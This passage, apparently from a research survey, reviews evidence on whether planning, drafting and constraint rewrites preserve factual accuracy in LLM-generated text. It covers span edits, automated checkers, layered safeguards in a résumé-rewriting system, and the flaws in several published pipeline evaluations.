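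Local edits improved measured accuracy only slightly. On 1,986 questions, they scored about 0.8 points higher than whole-answer rewrites on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answers, and an AI judge's scores showed no clear difference. The main advantage of local edits is that they can't change the surrounding text. The model can still write something false in the edited words, because the program checks that a source exists but not that it supports the new wording.

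The program also has to find the right place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) describes a system in which the model gives line numbers and a program copies the unedited lines. Every result was exact when the line numbers were correct, but only 9% to 25% of results were exact when the researchers randomly shifted the numbers by up to one line. Quoting a passage that occurs only once, as MemMend requires, avoids this problem.

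Span edits work well for removing a banned word, which might affect two or three sentences of the panel. They do little to protect the facts when a constraint, such as a reading level, affects almost every sentence. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) found a similar limit when updating summaries of developing events. Local repairs worked best for changed numbers and statuses, but writing a new summary gave better results overall because many updates affected several claims at once.

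### Comparing the draft with the rewrite

When a rewrite has to change most sentences, the next option is to compare the result with the draft. The simplest comparisons need no model. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) had a model paraphrase maths questions and try again if the numbers didn't match the original. This is too strict for a shortened text, because cutting a claim may also cut its number. A better rule is that every number in the rewrite must appear in the draft. The filters in *Reviser* (2026) also reject a version if a negation has changed or a word has been replaced by its opposite.

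Programs like these can't tell whether two different phrases mean the same thing. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) includes a small audit of two checkers. The one that searched for text patterns agreed with the audit's labels in 69.6% of clear cases, and the one that counted shared words agreed in only 35.8%. Some disagreements involved correct paraphrases or reformatted numbers, while in others the text reused the right words but changed the relationship between them.

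General similarity scores are even less suitable. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), models tried to reconstruct news articles from which a program had deleted words. With one deletion method, almost no facts survived, but the results still scored above 0.80 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning.

An entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text supports another, can recognise paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes. In *StepGap* (2026), the most common reason for missing an error was accepting a less specific fact, such as a year where the question asked for a full date. In an example from *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a sales assistant "accused the girl of stealing", and both a language model and an entailment checker took this to mean that the girl stole. A checker that treats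 an accusation as a fact may also miss a rewrite that drops the word "may", which is a reason to use a checklist like the one in Kaliutau's audit.

Checking whether the draft supports the rewrite can miss facts that the rewrite left out. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) adds a reverse check for statements in a patient's record that are missing from the summary. But comparing a rewrite with its draft can't catch errors that were already in the draft.

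### Layered checks on résumés

A comparison only protects the text if something happens when it fails. The strongest response is to restore the original wording. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, combine this with most of the other safeguards in a system that rewrites résumés to match job advertisements. It has five layers:

1. The prompt includes release dates for various technologies, so that the model doesn't credit someone with using a tool before it existed.
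2. A program compares the cloud-computing services named in each job before and after the rewrite. If a new provider appears, it restores the original text and asks the model to try again.
3. Another program counts the jobs and bullet points to detect missing ones.
4. Instructions forbid changes to details such as employers, degrees and the number of bullet points.
5. A separate model compares the résumés and can reject the new one.

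After three failed attempts, the system combines the best rewrite with parts of the original.

The test used 25 invented résumés and job advertisements designed to provoke errors. Without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano made 2.48 detected errors per résumé, GPT-4o-mini made 5.36 and Llama 3.1 8B made 4.44. With all five layers of safeguards, the models made between 0.04 and 0.12.

Most of that improvement isn't an independent result. Between 79% and 89% of the original errors were cloud services from the wrong provider, and the program that removed them was also the one that counted them, so the final count had to be zero. References to technology that didn't exist at the time are a fairer test, because a separate detector counted them:

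| Model | Temperature | Anachronisms without safeguards | Anachronisms with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.0 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Instructions did surprisingly well in the only test without the other layers, which used GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0. The detectors found no errors, compared with three when all five layers were active. The evidence that instructions fail in other settings is indirect. At temperature 1.0, the same model wrote that a bank analyst had worked with vector databases in a job that ended in 2019, even though the prompt contained the rules about dates. Indukuri and Agrawal didn't test instructions alone at that temperature or with the other two models, so the results can't show how much the programs add.

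The detectors, which looked for changes to employers and job titles, also missed inflated figures, such as an invented 90% improvement in speed. Two of the three errors that remained with all layers at temperature 0 were new job titles, such as "Lead Data Analyst" for "Senior Data Analyst". Indukuri and Agrawal consider these probable false alarms, but an employer checking references might count them as errors.

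Even restoring the original text can introduce errors. Indukuri and Agrawal write that the final merge can't lose a bullet point, but the procedure they describe fills gaps by position. Suppose a job has six bullet points and the model drops the second and third. Four remain, so the merge adds the original fifth and sixth. Those two then appear twice, and the second and third are still missing. A safe merge would have to match bullet points by content.

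### A six-claim note

Suppose a museum has a 65-word note on smallpox and needs to cut it to 45 words. The model's version has exactly 45, but it changes a date, drops a "may" and deletes an exception. Four checks compare it with the draft:

- The number and name check requires every number and name in the rewrite to appear somewhere in the draft.
- The qualifier check looks in each rewritten sentence for words such as "may", "about" and "except" that were in the draft sentence.
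- The support check asks a model whether the draft supports each sentence of the rewrite.
- The presence check asks a model whether each claim in the draft is still in the rewrite.

The table shows what each check should find. A dash means that there is no error and no alarm.

| Draft | Rewrite | Numbers and names | Qualifiers | Support | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. | The last natural smallpox case was in Somalia in 1979. | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
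| The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. | WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. | False alarm | – | – | – |
| Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. | It killed about three in ten patients. | – | – | – | – |
| Vaccination soon after exposure may prevent the disease. | Vaccination soon after exposure prevents it. | Missed | Caught | Caught by a strict checker | Probably missed |
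| Routine vaccination has ended, except for some laboratory workers. | Routine vaccination has ended. | Missed | Caught | Caught by a strict checker | Caught |
| Two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, officially hold the virus. | Two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, officially hold the virus. | – | – | – | – |

The number and name check takes almost no compute, but someone has to give it a list of abbreviations to stop it from wrongly flagging "WHO". It would also miss the wrong date if the rewrite had said 1980, because that year appears elsewhere in the draft. The qualifier check takes just as little compute and catches both subtler errors. However, it would flag an error if the model replaced "may prevent" with "can sometimes prevent", which is a fair paraphrase.

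The other two checks each need at least one extra model call, or six if the model judges one claim at a time. A lenient support check could accept "Routine vaccination has ended" because those words are in the draft. The presence check could accept "prevents" because the stronger claim seems to include the weaker one. It would also flag any claim the model deliberately dropped to save space, unless it was given a list of the claims that must stay.

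Restoring the three damaged sentences brings the note to 53 words, eight over the limit. Dropping the sentence about the two laboratories reduces it to 41 and leaves five claims that all match the draft. Replacing only the damaged words would instead bring the note to 51 words, and dropping the sentence about deaths, which is shorter, would be enough to reduce it to 44. Either way, the museum loses one claim but avoids printing three that the rewrite had changed.

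## Tests of whole pipelines

The experiments so far test one premise at a time. Combined stages could do better or worse than those results suggest, because the stages affect one another. For example, a plan that adds doubtful claims gives a corrective pass more to fix. No published experiment seems to combine a plan, a free draft and a constraint rewrite and then check whether the claims are true. VeriFact-CoT can't provide this evidence, because its figures don't fit its method. Other systems come closer, but each leaves out a stage or measures something other than truth.

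### Several plans and repeated edits

Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani (2026), in *Plan-and-Refine in RAG*, describe a system that answers open-ended questions in four steps:

1. A planner writes several plans. Each lists up to five aspects of the question, with a search query for each and a reason for including it.
2. The system retrieves documents for the queries, and a model writes one answer per plan.
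3. An editor revises each answer several times, with the plan and the documents in its prompt.
4. A small scoring model picks the version it expects to do best on factuality and coverage.

Factuality here is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a fixed collection of documents supports, and coverage is the share of relevant subtopics the answer addresses. The table gives results for answers by Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, to 200 questions from the ANTIQUE dataset.

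| Version | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no plan | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| Retrieval, no plan, model trained on the two scores | 53.8% | 60.5% |
| One plan, untrained planner | 63.2% | 55.1% |
| One plan, trained planner | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| 16 plans, no edits | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| One plan, 16 edits | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Full system (four plans, four rounds of edits) | 63.2% | 62.4% |

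Adding one untrained plan to ordinary retrieval raised coverage by almost 9 points and lowered factuality by almost 4. On 179 web search queries, coverage also rose, from 50.8% to 66.7%, and factuality fell from 67.2% to 63.3%.

Salemi and colleagues credit editing with improving factuality and extra plans with improving coverage. But factuality differs by only half a point between 16 edits of one answer and 16 unedited answers from different plans. In both cases the scoring model chose from many versions, which may explain much of the improvement over a single answer.

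The full system beat the trained baseline by 9.4 points in coverage and 1.8 in factuality, so the reported 13.1% gain in the combined score comes mostly from coverage. The researchers also trained the planner, the editor and the scoring model on the measure they used for the final test. ANTIQUE's documents are answers that people posted on Yahoo! Answers, so finding support for a claim in them is weak evidence that it is true. In 50 comparisons with the trained baseline, human judges modestly favored the full system for factual accuracy, preferring it 35% of the time and the baseline 9%, and calling the rest a tie.

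The baselines include a rough test of closed-book planning. Three small models answered without documents, either directly or after thinking step by step about what information the answer needed. Thinking step by step lowered coverage by 4 to 8 points for all three. Factuality rose by 2.4 points for one model and fell by 0.5 and 2.1 points for the other two.

### Articles written from supplied evidence

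In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a search by giving their system, QRAFT, a claim, a verdict on the claim and the evidence documents. QRAFT's task is to write an article explaining the verdict. A planner condenses each document into bullet points and writes an outline, and a writer turns these into a draft. If the draft doesn't meet a list of preferences, the planner changes the outline and the writer produces a new draft. An editor then sends the writer up to ten questions about unclear passages and lists edits for the writer to make.

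The researchers tested QRAFT on 1,227 claims. They counted a statement in a generated article as correct if a professional fact-checker's article about the same claim supported it. QRAFT scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini and 0.72 for a version of STORM limited to the same evidence.

Without the editorial review, the score was 0.81. Without the review or the outline, it was 0.79, still five points above the single prompt. More than half of QRAFT's lead therefore came from something other than the review and outline, such as its use of over 90% of the evidence, compared with about 30% for the single prompt. The review had a clearer effect on citations, reducing the share of links that weren't in the evidence from 3.5% to 1.3%. The single prompt's share was 2.3%.

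This is close to a test of truth, but it penalises correct statements that the fact-checker left out. Such scores can also favour very plain text. In a contest on the same task, *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that drafts by Qwen3 models scored lower than text built from a fixed template. Even a model-written introduction lowered the score, because the reference articles didn't support its claims.

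Professional fact-checkers found QRAFT's articles only slightly more fit to publish than the single prompt's. They rated articles about 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written each one. On a five-point scale, QRAFT averaged 3.25, the single prompt 3.16, STORM 2.00 and the human articles 4.83. The fact-checkers said they would rather write an article from scratch than use STORM's. They also noticed that QRAFT sometimes presented a statement as a general fact when it was true only in a particular context. Losing qualifications in this way also makes drift hard to detect, although here the loss occurred between the evidence and the article.

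### Following instructions in long texts and small models

CogWriter is a pipeline for writing texts of over 10,000 words with many instructions about what goes where. One task is to describe all 100 floors of a skyscraper, with a gym on floor 51 and a studio on every fifth floor. One model call plans what each floor contains and checks the plan against the instructions. Separate calls then adjust the plan for each floor, write the description and correct its length.

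Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed three kinds of instruction with an average accuracy of 74% when using the pipeline, compared with 47% in a single call. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 39% to 55%. Part of the gain came from avoiding refusals, since GPT-4o often replied to a single call that a year of diary entries was too much for one response. They did not measure factual accuracy, which would mean little for text about an imaginary skyscraper.

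One of CogWriter's ablations bears on constraint rewrites. Removing the length correction shortened GPT-4o-mini's texts by about 7% and changed instruction accuracy by only one point, so the correction seems to have left the required items in place. But the benchmark checks only those items, such as which floor the gym is on, and would miss a change to any other detail. Removing either of the two checks on the plan had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 50% in one case and 45% in the other.

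Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Size*, tested a pipeline of planning, writing, checking and retrying on small models. Gemma 4 E2B completed 20 of 24 tasks with the whole pipeline and 19 without the planning stage. The difference was one task, a summary of at most 200 characters. The model wrote 248 characters without a plan and 193 with a plan that repeated the limit. Cho ran each task once, and one person scored the results for task success, not factual accuracy.

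Cho attributes 24.7% of the pipeline's total gain to planning, but the total gain was only four tasks. With another small model, Qwen3.5 2B, the pipeline succeeded on 18 of the 21 tasks that didn't need a web search, while a plain prompt succeeded on 20. Both Cho's pipeline and CogWriter give the planner the constraints. Their results support planning around the constraints, but don't test whether it helps to withhold them until the end.

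### Ratings of finished documents

Two systems from 2026 have stages much like plan, draft and rewrite, but their evaluations give little evidence about factual accuracy. In *GEIS*, Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026) had GPT-5.4 write articles on 20 Wikipedia topics in six stages: clarifying the request, planning, drafting, auditing, refining and delivering. Another model graded the articles out of 100. GEIS averaged 82.1, and GPT-5.4 writing directly averaged 74.1.

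Only 3.2 of those eight points were for content, a category that combines correctness with depth and relevance. Another 2.2 were for images and diagrams. GEIS also loaded tools for collecting evidence from the web, but the direct version did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues then turned the grader's criticisms into new writing rules, such as a minimum number of sources, and the average score for structure and content rose from 82.90 to 86.95. The new articles covered the same 20 topics as the articles the grader had criticized, so the gain may be smaller on other topics.

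Aegix Pulse is a commercial system for writing social-media posts. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, report that they switched off its planning stage and its checking and repair stage for their experiment, so the results don't show whether either stage works. To test what information a reviser should get, they had DeepSeek-V3 revise each of 48 posts twice, once with only the existing post and the requested change, and once with the original task and a description of the brand as well. The score for preserving the rest of the post was 4.75 out of 5 with the fuller prompt and 4.46 with the shorter one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

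The AI judge gave both kinds of revision a perfect average of 5.0 for preserving facts, but human reviewers found a factual error or a broken constraint in 63 of 240 texts (26%). These findings don't directly contradict each other, because most of the 240 texts were first drafts and the 63 include texts with broken constraints. The first two reviewers agreed no better than chance, and a third settled their disagreements.

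*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that comes closer to the whole sequence. The system answers each question in a tender by planning, drafting, checking the draft against the buyer's exact requirements, and doing a final quality check. On one tender, an AI judge rated its answers at least as good as the company's own bid in 40 of 55 sections and found one unsupported claim. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version without the stages, so the result can't show what the stages contributed. Of the 70 gaps they classified in the weaker answers, 48 concerned information the system had never received.

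### Rule-heavy prompts and stronger models

Yu and colleagues predict that their four stages would do harm if they used one of the strongest models instead of their mid-level one, but they haven't tested this. They base this prediction on an experiment with single prompts. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared a plain request to think step by step with a stricter prompt that told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and show every calculation.

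GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 school maths problems with the strict prompt and 93 with the plain one, but GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, solving 94.00% of 1,317 problems instead of 96.36%. The strict prompt's rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice. Khan thinks the same rules made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

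GPT-4o's advantage is only four problems and could be due to chance. GPT-5's loss is about 31 problems, which is stronger evidence, although Khan ran each prompt only once. The paper gives GPT-5 a version name dated October 2024, ten months before the model's release, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

The result doesn't clearly support Yu and colleagues' prediction, because Khan changed the rules within one call, not the number of calls. If rules hurt a strong model's performance while it works, that could equally be a reason to apply them in a later pass. The result is weak evidence for either reading, because the rules were about how to reason and the answers were numbers.

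### Three ways to seem more factual

A pipeline can raise its precision by deleting claims. Suppose a draft makes 40 claims and a revision leaves 20:

| Text | Claims | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| After revision | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Precision rises by ten points, but the text loses 14 true claims along with six false ones. Yu and colleagues' system had a similar problem. An early version of its quality pass was allowed to remove anything that seemed unsubstantiated, and in one bid it cut between 40% and 75% of the strongest evidence. The model treated a measured result or a named technology as unsupported if the sentence didn't also mention an architecture or a standard. The pass is no longer allowed to delete text, and the software flags any pass that shortens an answer by more than 15%. A fair evaluation would report the number of true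 claims as well as precision, and compare the pipeline with a single-pass text of the same length.

Pipelines also use more computation than the single calls they are compared with. CogWriter used about 2.8 times as many output tokens as its baselines and ten times as many tokens in total. Extra computation can help even when the added text has no useful content. For example, repeating "Let me think." helped with short factual answers. One way to make the comparison fairer is to let the single-pass model write several answers and keep the best.

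Salemi and colleagues tried this with 16 answers per question, but factuality for Gemma with retrieval fell slightly, from 59.0% to 58.1%. They chose the answer with a general relevance ranker, while their own system used a selector trained on factuality and coverage. Giving two methods the same number of attempts is a fair comparison only if both choose among them in the same way.

Finally, many systems add retrieval and planning at the same time, as GEIS does. The plan then gets credit for facts that came from a search. Even when the methods with and without a plan can both search, the plan may help only by leading the search to better documents, as it seems to have done in plan-based retrieval. QRAFT avoids the problem by giving every method the same evidence. For a system that does its own searching, researchers could run the planned searches and then give the results to a model that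 writes without the plan.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would vary three things independently:

- whether the model makes a plan
- whether it receives the constraints while writing or in a later rewrite
- whether it makes a corrective revision

These choices give eight versions of the pipeline. Running each with hidden reasoning on and off makes 16 conditions per model, all with the same subjects and constraints. The models should be current, since much of the evidence comes from older models that make more errors and lose more accuracy to formatting. Closed-book writing and writing from a fixed set of documents need separate runs.

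Every condition should have the same total token budget, including hidden reasoning. Conditions with fewer calls could use their remaining tokens to generate additional complete answers, and the same selector could choose among the answers in every condition.

Checkers who don't know which condition produced a text should judge each claim in both the draft and the final version true or false. They should then compare the two versions side by side, because scoring them separately missed most of the loss in the tests with banned words. Recording which claims the rewrite kept, dropped, added, corrected or made false would measure c and d directly, and show whether a weak final text came from the draft or the rewrite.

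The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 92% precision at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 independent claims per condition, or 128 texts with 25 claims each. Errors tend to cluster in texts on obscure subjects, so the test would probably need more texts than that. GEIS used 20 topics, and Cho used 24 tasks.

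Two studies have already used parts of this design. Song tested seven writing methods with the same model and judge, but had the methods extract outlines from existing texts and scored how well the outlines matched. *FrankenReport* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts to test whether more computation improves long reports, and gives token counts for the sketched, verified and expanded drafts. The expanded sections are more than twice as long as the sketches, so comparing them also requires accounting for length.

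*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) has the most useful comparison. It tests ways of making uncertain claims less specific, using 183 requests for biographies and a set of questions from 38 subject areas. In one condition the model makes these changes while writing, and in another it revises a finished answer. This is close to a comparison of single-pass and two-pass writing on factual text, but the revision is meant to change the claims, so it is corrective revision, not a constraint rewrite. Adding a word limit or a banned word to both conditions, with an instruction to leave the claims alone, would bring the experiment much closer to the one needed here.
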